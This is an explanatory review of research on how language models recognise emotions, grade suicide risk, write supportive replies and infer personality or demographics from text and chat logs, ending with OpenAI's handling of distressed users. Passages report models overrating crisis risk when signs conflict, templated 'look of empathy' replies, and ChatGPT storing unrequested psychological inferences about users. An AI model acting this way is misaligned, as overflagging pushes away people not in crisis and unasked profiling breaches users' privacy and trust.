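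Lv and colleagues found that different models made the same mistake in both languages, reading restrained resistance as passive hurt. In one workplace item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without explaining what is wrong with it. The junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The experts took this as polite pushback and labelled it aversion and dissatisfaction, but most models answered "grievance". Here "grievance" means the hurt of being treated unfairly, and probably translates the Chinese word *weiqu*. As with Rachel's "Forget it!", the difference matters for the reply.

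Still, the junior colleague could easily feel both, and Mary could be jealous or humiliated. These labels are also on the list, but none of them matches the answer key. Sarcasm and face-saving politeness mostly hide hostile feelings, whose labels overlap most, as they did in DialogBench's quarrels. Some of the drop may therefore come from models choosing near-synonyms rather than missing the hidden emotion. A human baseline would help separate the two.

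Another problem with the English scores is that the team chose the labels partly for their relevance to emotional expression in Chinese, and some are odd in English. The positive emotions include "complacency" and "longing", and the neutral ones include "sentiment" and "care". Back-translation confirmed that the scenarios kept their meaning, but an English speaker would rarely call a feeling "grievance". Lv and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the Chinese and English scores to culture, because Chinese speakers leave more unsaid and models have to learn this from text. If that were the main reason, one might expect the Chinese items to be harder for models, but they were easier.

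FACET shows that models, including the strongest of mid-2025, name feelings much more reliably when the speaker describes them than when a listener has to work them out from the situation. It doesn't include simple questions about what the speakers said, so it can't show how much worse models are at reading hidden emotion than at tracking context in the same dialogues.

### Rating the danger

For the crisis task, a model reads a case description and assigns one of five levels. Level 1 is passive suicidal thoughts, and level 2 is active thoughts without a concrete plan. Level 3 adds a plan and the means, level 4 adds the intention to act, and level 5 adds an attempt or preparations for one. Random guessing would score 20%.

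Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 72% in English and 77% in Chinese, followed by GPT-5 with 64% and 73%. The other seven models scored 42% to 58% in English and 34% to 60% in Chinese. Scores varied more between models on this task than on any other with an answer key, possibly because some developers have put more work into training their models to detect suicidal thoughts.

Models had the most trouble with levels 2 to 4. One case is a 15-year-old under pressure at school who cries at night, has written a note asking whether anyone would care if he disappeared, and shows other warning signs. But his grades are holding up and he has just invited classmates to play basketball. The experts rated this case level 2. Lv and colleagues found that most models tended to rate the danger too high when alarming and reassuring signs conflicted. They suggest this is because safety training penalises a missed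 crisis more heavily than a false alarm.

The paper doesn't report how often models rated too high and how often too low. In its main example, a user complains about stress at work but is looking forward to a holiday, and several models gave an elevated rating because of isolated negative phrases. This example is slightly unfair to the models because the scale has no level for a person without suicidal thoughts, so every available answer is too high unless the full item mentions such thoughts.

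*Beyond the Flag* (2026) offers some independent support, though mostly about moderation tools, the automatic filters that flag harmful content, rather than LLMs. It tested how well systems grade the severity of suicide risk in posts. The filters labelled far too many posts as describing an attempt. The best filter had an F1 of 0.71 on attempts and 0.18 on suicidal thoughts. LLMs with clinical instructions graded severity better, with a macro F1 of up to 0.56 against 0.40 for the best filter. Clinical instructions may therefore reduce the overrating, but the comparison changed both the system and the instructions, so it can't show which one mattered.

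Overrating risk is the safer mistake, but Lv and colleagues point out that it can push away people who are not in an emergency. The case descriptions also list risks and protective factors side by side, which real users in crisis seldom do.

### GPT-5 recognises the feeling and gets the reply wrong

GPT-5 had the second-best average in both English and Chinese on the tasks with answer keys, but its replies ranked eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked sixth at recognition and reasoning in English and first at replying.

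The anniversary example shows what the judge disliked. A woman took the day off and prepared a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home at ten without a gift, although a week earlier he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. She smiled through the meal but was deeply hurt. ByteDance's Doubao asked whether it had felt like something was stuck in her chest while she forced that smile, and pointed out that he could remember someone else's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and "optional solution menus".

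GPT-5 evidently detected that she was upset, but its reply left out the particular reason the evening hurt so much. Lv and colleagues call this habit "solution-output mode". The table gives GPT-5's rank among the nine models on each of the five reply tasks.

| What the reply should do | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the user's tone | 9th | 9th |
| Show understanding of the feeling | 8th | 9th |
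| Help the user explore the feeling | 5th | 9th |
| Help the user cope | 2nd | 8th |
| Sound natural | 9th | 9th |

In English, GPT-5 was good at helping the user cope, which its replies apparently focused on. Its low overall rank comes mainly from its scores for tone, understanding and naturalness.

The paper describes a general split between recognition and reply quality, but the evidence is weaker than the GPT-5 example suggests. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.3 in each language, which could easily be chance with so few models. The results do rule out a close positive link, at least with this judge. Lubrano and colleagues also found in AttuneBench that reading emotion and predicting the preferred reply were nearly unrelated.

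### A judge with firm views on style

Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies in FACET in pairs, using detailed criteria written by psychologists. No users rated the replies. For emotionally distressed users, the criteria favour short replies. English replies between 300 and 480 words lose one level of any advantage, and longer ones have to be much better to win. The criteria for naturalness also penalise phrasing such as "first, second" and more than three suggestions, which puts models that tend to write lists at a disadvantage.

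These preferences are reasonable, and the team checked the judge against three psychological experts, who labelled replies to 75 questions. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.64 overall, slightly below GPT-5's 0.67, but it agreed with them better on naturalness (0.57, against 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.33 to 0.41 for five others). The team chose Gemini partly for its agreement on naturalness. That makes sense, but a judge chosen for its sensitivity to formulaic replies will mark them down. Gemini didn't obviously favour itself, since it ranked its own English replies seventh.

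Other evidence on LLM judges is mixed. *Echo-N1* (2025) found general-purpose models unreliable at judging empathetic replies, even with strong prompting. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a comparison of 70,000 ratings in which LLM judges agreed reliably with experts about the guidance in a reply. Agreement about empathy appeared high, but the estimates were very uncertain.

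The size of the rating differences is also hard to interpret. Lv and colleagues call the ratings Elo scores, after the system used in chess, where a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Doubao's overall Chinese rating was 427 points above GPT-5's. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-5 should have won about 8% of their comparisons, but it won 35%, not counting draws. Kimi's English rating was 314 points above GPT-5's, which implies that GPT-5 would win 14%, but it won 1.4%. The team used a related system that also takes into account how clearly a reply wins. Only the rankings are reliable, and even those depend on the judge.

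*HEART* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In this benchmark, 12 people and 16 models wrote the next message in 300 emotional-support conversations. Three of the people answered each one, and judges compared the replies without knowing who had written them. GPT-5 ranked first, Kimi K2 fifth, the best human writer ninth and Gemini 2.5 Pro twelfth. When human raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's 47% of the time and the person's 36%.

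Hippocratic AI, one of the organisations behind HEART, makes the second-placed model, which is a conflict of interest. That doesn't explain GPT-5's position, but the criteria probably do. HEART's LLM judges ranked GPT-5 first for picking up the details of the situation and for staying within the task, but only sixth for sounding like a thoughtful person. Both benchmarks therefore place GPT-5 lower on naturalness than on giving help, although they give naturalness different weight. Neither includes the views of the person who needed the support, so they don't show what a particular user would have preferred.

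### Does human feedback reward the look of empathy?

Lv and colleagues suggest that the gap between recognising and replying may come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains assistants to give the kind of reply that people prefer. They think this may teach models "stochastic empathy", a statistical imitation of emotional language, instead of real reasoning about feelings.

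FACET can't test this because it doesn't include versions of the same model from before and after RLHF, and the models that replied best are assistants too. GPT-5 is also an awkward example. If its training had rewarded the appearance of empathy above everything else, one would expect a reply full of sympathy and short on practical help, but the judge complained of nearly the opposite.

The first half of the argument, that people like the look of empathy, has better support. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identified ten supportive tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating feelings and giving advice, in replies to Reddit posts. One template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies by three LLMs, but 40% of those by people with a background in psychology. It begins with paraphrasing and validation, continues with advice and information,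 and may add more reassurance along the way. On a second set of posts with newer models, it fitted 60% to 83% of the LLM replies and 6% of those by Reddit users.

Raters nevertheless found the LLMs' replies more empathic than people's, scoring them 4.1 to 4.2 on average against 3.7. This contradicts the claim by Lv and colleagues that users take templates as a sign of inauthenticity. They based that claim on Gemini's judgments, not users'. If the people who rate replies for RLHF have similar tastes, the training would reinforce the template.

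People may tire of it in longer use. A rater who sees a single reply can't tell that the next person got the same one, but a regular user soon can. In *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025), users said they wanted a chatbot to acknowledge their feelings before suggesting actions, disliked generic language, and noticed that the empathy faded later in a conversation. Their wish for acknowledgment first fits the criticism in FACET that solutions come too soon.

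Little evidence supports the second half of the argument, that RLHF makes models worse at reading emotion. In Keeman's experiments, assistant training barely changed how well probes could detect emotion inside models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both had extensive assistant training, were among the best at recognising emotions in FACET. A proper test would use an open model with published versions from each stage of training, and give every version the same hidden-emotion items and the same upset users to answer.

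Such a test should include conversations like 20 of those in HEART, in which the person seeking help was angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept it. Human responders were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. The leading models did better than the average person in ordinary conversations but only as well in these. A model that mistook the junior colleague's irritation for hurt would also reassure someone who was pushing back.

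## Personality inferred from interviews and diaries

Researchers test personality perception directly by giving a model something a person has said, asking it for Big Five scores, and comparing these with the person's own answers to a questionnaire. Neither DialogBench nor AttuneBench required a model to infer personality, since DialogBench tested personality following and AttuneBench supplied a psychological profile.

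Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. A group at Kent State University found that models' personality scores bore little relation to how people described themselves. A group led from the University of Michigan found that the scores matched people's self-descriptions about as well as the ratings of friends and relatives usually do, or better.

### Interviews about stressful lives

In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can infer Big Five traits from interviews with 555 American adults. The interviews came from five earlier projects on how adults adjust to stress. The participants were 254 people who had been through an injury or traumatic event, 103 firefighters, 84 first-year college students, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis and 53 other adults. An interviewer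 asked what they had done the day before, then asked about experiences such as a frightening event at work. In the same session, 518 of them completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with two items per trait.

Four models read the transcripts: GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, and two open 70-billion-parameter models, one from Meta and one from DeepSeek. They rated each person from 1 to 5 on the ten items and on the five traits.

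On single items, correlations between the models' ratings and self-reports ranged from −0.18 to 0.27. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest, on "tends to be lazy". All the models had negative correlations on "is outgoing, sociable", so the people they rated as more outgoing tended to rate themselves as slightly less so. For whole traits, the highest correlation was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness, and no kappa exceeded 0.11.

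The models were consistent, though. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, with the parts of each interview in a different order. Its trait scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 means that repeated ratings are identical. Different models also agreed with one another on traits, at 0.54 to 0.76. They agreed much more with each other than with the people they were rating, as Connelly and Ones also found for strangers. The models probably share assumptions about how a conscientious or anxious person talks.

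Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed their accuracy, and agreement between models fell to between 0.11 and 0.34. Each model listed cues in the interview and considered what they implied before giving a score. Zhu and colleagues found that the written reasoning often focused on striking but misleading details.

One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. A model rated this person 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but the self-rating was 2.0. The model had treated an unusually social week as evidence of a sociable disposition, confusing a state with a trait. Zhu and colleagues write that people can easily tell the two apart, but they did not have people rate the interviews, and a stranger reading about that week might well have made the same mistake.

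### Diaries and streams of thought

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used two sets of recordings. In one, people said whatever was on their mind, and in the other, people recorded a short video diary every day. Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, scored the transcripts without further training. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the two sets covered more than 160 people, and the researchers asked the models to answer personality questions as each person would.

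The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several benchmarks from earlier research, including ratings by other people and predictions by purpose-built machine learning models. The average of all the models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

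Agreement between self and others is a useful comparison because it shows how well someone with far more information than a transcript can do. In Connelly and Ones's data, agreement was .37 to .48 for family members and .08 to .22 for strangers. If Wright and colleagues used a similar benchmark, their models reached about .4 or more, while the best Kent State result falls between the ranges for strangers and family.

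The University of Michigan article also says that the models' ratings often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but it adds that the study did not compare the models with friends or family. The benchmark comes from other studies, in which relatives rated different people, often with different questionnaires. The samples are also small. With 108 people, the size of the diary group, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.23 to 0.55.

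*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, describes the diaries in more detail and uses them to measure psychological problems. The 108 participants recorded about 15 diaries each. Every day they had about a minute to describe the day's most significant event, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each diary from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problems, and the researchers averaged the scores.

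Across people, these averages correlated at 0.42 with the participants' own daily reports, ranging from 0.32 to 0.61. The match was closest for negative affectivity, a tendency to feel distress that is close to neuroticism. The models were worse at telling whether someone was having a better or worse day than usual, with an average correlation of 0.28. Even with two weeks of diaries, they also did less well on anankastia, which includes rigid perfectionism. Their anankastia scores related differently to other measures, such as interpersonal problems, than the self-reports did.

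The 0.42 correlation is not directly comparable with those from Kent State. It comes from a statistical model that first estimates each person's typical level and removes some of the day-to-day noise, which raises the correlation. It also concerns psychological problems rather than the Big Five.

### Amount and kind of text

The diaries gave the models less to read than the Kent State interviews did. Fifteen entries of 120 words make about 1,800 words, while the average interview had 2,955.

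Zhu and colleagues also tested how interview length affects GPT-4.1 Mini's results. With only the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, the correlations for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose to about 0.22 and 0.21. The full interview did not improve them further and increased the average error. However, full interviews gave a correlation of 0.25 for conscientiousness in the main experiment, so the 1,000-word and full interviews are best treated as roughly equal.

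More occasions probably matter more than more words. In the research that Bauditz and colleagues cite, differences between people accounted for 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary states. Suppose the share is *p* = 0.25. The share of the variation in an average over *k* separate days that reflects lasting differences between people is then

*k* × *p* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *p*).

The trait's share of the variance in average behaviour is 0.25 for one day and 3.75 / 4.5, or about 0.83, for 15 days. The highest possible correlation with the trait is the square root of this share, so a perfect reader of behaviour could reach at most 0.5 from one day and 0.91 from fifteen. An interview covers more than a single day, because people also talk about other times in their lives. Still, a sociable week gets much less weight in a two-week diary than in an interview about that week.

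The topics differed as well. The Kent State interviewers asked about particular hardships, and a person's account of an accident may reveal more about the accident than about the person. Ringwald and colleagues think short recordings are unusually informative when people can choose what to talk about, because they choose what matters most to them. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Kent State study, also suggests that the unconstrained material may partly explain the better Michigan results.

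A model may do better still when it can ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot held a guided conversation with each participant, and its scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire. The paper compares this with 0.29 to 0.33 in an earlier study of Facebook posts and suggests that the chatbot did better because it could follow up on ambiguous answers. But a guided conversation can come close to asking people directly how organised or outgoing they are, so it may partly work like a questionnaire.

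### Missing words, prompts and models

The Kent State team may have made the task harder when it prepared the transcripts. It put everything in lower case, removed the punctuation and deleted *stopwords*, the very common words that older text-analysis programs ignore. The standard English list includes "I", "was", "not", "at" and "all". If a participant said "I was not nervous at all", only "nervous" would be left.

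The follow-up corrected this by giving GPT-5 Mini the interviews in conversational form, with the interviewer's questions included. Its correlations were still only 0.16 for conscientiousness and between −0.09 and 0.07 for the other four traits, and step-by-step reasoning again made almost no difference. The deleted words therefore can't be the main reason for the weak results, at least for GPT-5 Mini.

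The prompts also differed. In the follow-up, the models were told to act as a psychologically insightful agent and score the speaker, while the Michigan group had them answer as if they were the speaker. The Michigan prompt may suit self-reports better, because the model has to predict how people would describe themselves, including how modestly or generously. Nobody seems to have tried both prompts on the same recordings.

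The Kent State models were also smaller or older than several that the Michigan group used for the diaries, and Zhu and colleagues scored each model separately. Averaging helps because some errors differ between models and cancel out. If each of *k* models has a correlation *r* with the self-reports and the models have a correlation of *c* with one another, the correlation of their average with the self-reports is

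*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)).

With seven models, *r* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.6, this gives 0.25 × √(7 / 4.6), or 0.31. The gain is modest, and the estimate is optimistic for Kent State, where 0.25 was the best model's score on its best trait. Averaging would not help if the scores were unrelated to the self-reports.

### Correcting for an unreliable questionnaire

Part of the disagreement comes from random error in the questionnaire, such as hasty answers or misread items. The questionnaire's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people.

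Random error doesn't change how the true scores vary together with the model's estimates, but it spreads the questionnaire scores out more. With a reliability of 0.6, the scores have a standard deviation 1/√0.6 times that of the true scores. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the two standard deviations, so the observed value is smaller than the true one by a factor of √0.6. To undo this, one divides by the same factor:

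corrected *r* = observed *r* / √reliability = 0.25 / √0.6 ≈ 0.32.

In the Kent State sample, the estimated reliability (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the items for one trait. It may somewhat underestimate the reliability of the BFI-10, because the two items for each trait often cover different aspects of that trait. At a reliability of 0.43, even perfect predictions of people's true openness would only reach a correlation of 0.65 with their questionnaire scores. Openness was hard to predict with almost every method in the follow-up, probably in part because of the questionnaire. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) also warns that short questionnaires usually give low resolution and weaker results.

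For conscientiousness, the correction raises GPT-4.1 Mini's correlation from 0.25 to 0.30. If averaging seven models first raised the correlation to 0.31, correcting it would give 0.37, the lower end of the range for family members. But a fair comparison would also correct the family members' figures, which would be too low if their questionnaires were unreliable. The correction also cannot make a near-zero correlation substantial. GPT-5 Mini's 0.07 for agreeableness would rise only to about 0.1.

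Questionnaire reliability and averaging could therefore explain a good part of the difference between the two studies for conscientiousness, but almost none of it for the other traits. The corrected figure describes agreement with a hypothetical, perfectly reliable questionnaire, and the correction doesn't make the model's estimate for any particular person more accurate.

### Generous ratings, or strange self-reports

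All four models in the Kent State study gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones. The excess was largest for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where the models rated up to nearly 300 more people as high than had rated themselves that way. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which may lead models to treat a friendly, articulate character as the default.

Models' descriptions of themselves fit this idea. In a study covered in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. A model that starts from such a profile and adjusts too little for each person would rate almost everyone too favorably. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so this bias alone wouldn't explain the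 weak correlations.

The Kent State self-reports are odd. People usually rate themselves above the midpoint on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the averages in this sample were 2.63 and 2.74 out of 5, the lowest of the five traits. On "does a thorough job", the models appear to have put about 200 too few people in the low group, so at least that many of the 518 participants, about a hundred of whom were firefighters, must have rated themselves low. The Llama model's estimates for "tends to be lazy" were off by 2.6 points on average, while answering 3 for everybody could never be off by more than 2.

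Perhaps the five projects did not all store the answers the same way, with 1 meaning "disagree strongly" in some and "agree strongly" in others. Models that judged people correctly would then look too generous, and their correlations would shrink or turn negative. This is a guess that outsiders can't check, because the interviews and scores are not public. If it is right, the Kent State results underestimate the models' accuracy and overstate their flattering bias.

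### Training on questionnaire scores

In the follow-up, Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the interviews and self-reports of 80% of the participants and tested them on the remaining 20%, about 104 people. They trained and tested GPT-4.1 Mini twice with the same settings. They also tried a simpler method in which OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns each interview into a list of numbers and a regression predicts the trait scores from those numbers. The table shows the correlations with self-reports.

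| Trait | GPT-5 Mini, zero-shot | Regression | GPT-4.1 Mini, first training run | GPT-4.1 Mini, second training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |

A correlation of 0.72 is far higher than family members reach. Correcting for the reliability of the conscientiousness scale would raise it to 0.86, which is hard to believe for a short interview about the previous day and some stressful events.

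The model may have learned to recognise each person's group and predict that group's average score, rather than to infer personality. The five groups answered different questions, so an interview about fires almost certainly comes from a firefighter. This strategy can work well if firefighters, students and patients have different average scores. If some projects stored their answers on a reversed scale, the averages would differ most for traits on which people rate themselves far from the midpoint, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Training improved predictions most for these two traits.

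The results with less training data suggest the same thing. With a smaller OpenAI text-embedding model, regression on 82 people predicted conscientiousness better (0.58) than regression on all 414 (0.48). A regression should need many examples to learn subtle links between language and personality, but few to learn that five groups have different averages. Zhu and colleagues instead suspect that a fixed setting in their regression hurt performance with larger samples. Measuring correlations within each group, or training on four groups and testing on the fifth, would help settle which explanation is right.

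The comparison also uses only one split of the participants. With 104 people, a result of 0.72 is compatible with a true value between about 0.61 and 0.80. Results can vary widely between identical training runs, as they did for extraversion (0.39 and 0.17).

Other studies also support the finding that training helps. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which used a large sample of open-ended answers, models agreed more with self-reports the more they were customized, and zero-shot models did worst. Even before LLMs, models trained on social media posts approached or surpassed the accuracy of people who judged from limited cues, according to *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*. Training teaches a model how a particular population fills in a particular questionnaire, much as training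 on labelled sitcom lines teaches it the annotators' habits. Whether the skill carries over to other people and questionnaires needs a separate test.

### Personality in chatbot logs

People talk about themselves in interviews and diaries, but they mostly ask an AI assistant to do things. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model also used in the emotion studies, to place each user in one of three classes for each personality trait.

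The classifiers beat random guessing in some cases but not all. The largest gain mentioned in the study's abstract is for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, accuracy was about 48%, so the classifier misclassified about half the users.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracies of up to 61%. Predictions were most accurate for agreeableness and emotional stability and least accurate for conscientiousness, and longer chat histories improved accuracy. The 61% is the best result among many combinations of trait and chat type, so typical accuracy must be lower. It is also hard to judge without knowing the class sizes.

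Conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict from the Kent State interviews but the hardest to predict from the chat logs. The chat result makes some sense, because organised and disorganised people both ask for help with emails, and the assistant's help hides the difference. The contrast may be another sign that the interview results for conscientiousness reflect something other than personality.

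This study shows what someone could extract from stored logs after training a classifier on several hundred users with known scores, not what an assistant infers during a chat. The nearest evidence on that is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), which tested an assistant model without further training, but on demographic facts instead of traits. Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users said outright who they were. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then guessed each user's country, gender and age group.

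The model did well on average, with a weighted F1 of 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, and the first 5% of a user's history contained most of the signal. Age was harder, at 0.51. The errors were concentrated in certain groups. The model misclassified half of the women as men, often classified Pakistani and Nigerian users as Americans or Britons, and placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age group. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found four stereotypes behind its predictions. It tended to associate writing about technical subjects with men, technical skills with the West, fluent English with Americans, and contemporary interests with youth.

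Personality is harder to verify than gender, so similar errors would be harder to notice. A model could assign a woman who asks mostly about code the personality it associates with male programmers. Shared stereotypes could also partly explain why the Kent State models agreed so well with one another.

ChatGPT already stores psychological information about its users in the "memories" it saves for future chats. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), researchers examined the memories of regular users who had requested their data under European data protection law and donated it. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), the researchers found 2,050 entries about 65 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of these without being asked, and 52% contained detailed psychological information.

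Some of the entries in ChatGPT's memory were inferences. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, which is a safe guess. Inferring from a single request that someone is anxious or a perfectionist would be far less safe, but that note could influence every later chat in the same way. The published figures count the psychological entries without checking whether they match how users see themselves, and OpenAI has changed the memory system since the researchers collected the data.

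### Accuracy for groups and for one user

Language models can predict general patterns in personality. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted how strongly the answers to different questionnaire items go together, for example whether people who call themselves talkative also call themselves outgoing. Their predictions were more accurate than those of most laypeople and most academic experts.

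Models can also predict people's average answers to questions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which GPT-4 estimated the average score on each question before anyone had answered it. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions based on the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, and at 0.85 for questions based on astrology.

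These results are impressive, but they don't require any information about an individual. A model can predict that most people agree with "I care about my friends" without being able to predict whether a particular user does. It could even predict the average extraversion of firefighters and of students perfectly while its estimates within each group were uncorrelated with the self-reports.

Correlations across individuals, such as those in the two main studies, give some information about a single user, but less than they seem to. If scores are roughly normally distributed and the correlation is *r*, the chance that a model correctly identifies which of two people scores higher on a trait is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The chance that it correctly places one person above or below the average is the same.

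| Correlation with self-reports | Example | Share of variation explained | Right about which of two people scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Best zero-shot trait score, Kent State interviews | 6% | 58% |
| 0.42 | Average for psychological problems, diaries | 18% | 64% |
| 0.72 | Best trained model, Kent State interviews | 52% | 76% |

If a company showed a million users one of two versions of an advertisement, depending on whether a model rated them as introverted or extraverted, a correlation of 0.25 would match about 580,000 users to the right version, compared with 500,000 by tossing a coin. The extra 80,000 could be very valuable to the company or to someone running a propaganda campaign. The researchers who ran the chat log study also considered the risks small for individuals but major at large scale.

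An assistant that adapts its tone to a user's supposed introversion would be wrong 42% of the time at that level of accuracy, and more than a third of the time at the diary study's. For the user with the cover letter, it would have only two messages to go on, compared with two weeks of diaries in the study. Asking the user whether they want blunt or gentle edits would be quicker and more reliable.

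## ChatGPT and users in distress: what misreading costs

Misjudging whether someone wants blunt or gentle edits does little harm, but some ChatGPT users are suicidal or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group.

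OpenAI does not seem to have published newer shares. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares still hold, about 700,000 of those users have possible psychosis or mania, and about 1.5 million are in each of the other two groups.

All of these are observer labels assigned by a program. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the estimates a lot, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 1,500 users in a million are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the others. It then flags 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. If it instead flags one in 100 of the others, it wrongly flags about 10,000 people, and only about 12% of the flagged users are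 at risk. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates.

### How often people bring emotional matters to an assistant

The share of ChatGPT conversations that involve a user in distress depends heavily on the definition. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21% qualified when the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

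Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted a much broader set of conversations, those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. Roughly 6% of these included such requests. Health (27%) and careers (26%) made up over half of the requests, followed by relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

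Many people who ask for guidance are presumably calm, so the 6% figure doesn't measure how many users are distressed. Both counts also leave out people like the user with the cover letter, who is anxious but only asks for an edit. Nobody seems to know how common such conversations are.

### How OpenAI defined and graded a good reply

OpenAI wrote guides, called taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how a model should and shouldn't respond. A good reply points a suicidal user to professional help such as a helpline. If a user prefers ChatGPT to people, a good reply encourages them to stay in touch with others. If a user has delusions, the model should respond to the fear without confirming the belief. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model tells them that nothing in the sky can do this, offers calming exercises, and asks which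 part feels most frightening.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the update, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. OpenAI released the updated model on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks.

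The company measured the results in three ways.

| Area | Real conversations: fall in replies that break the guides | Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired replies | Automated test: replies that follow the guides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

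The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns show comparisons with earlier versions of GPT-5, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The automated test uses conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI gives only relative changes for the clinicians' ratings, so a 39% fall could be from 40% of replies to 24%, or from 10% to 6%.

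When two clinicians rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, that would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, the low end of which is about the level of the students who labelled *Friends*. If one in five was undesirable, it would be 0.09 to 0.28. A score of 97% on the automated test therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide, which some clinicians would have written differently.

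The figures for real conversations also leave out users whose distress OpenAI's detector misses, however bad the reply was, because OpenAI can only grade conversations that it has identified as sensitive.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

Some messages are warning signs only in light of earlier ones. A request for help with a letter to a brother looks ordinary unless the same person wrote the day before that they saw no reason to go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced *safety summaries* for such cases. A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

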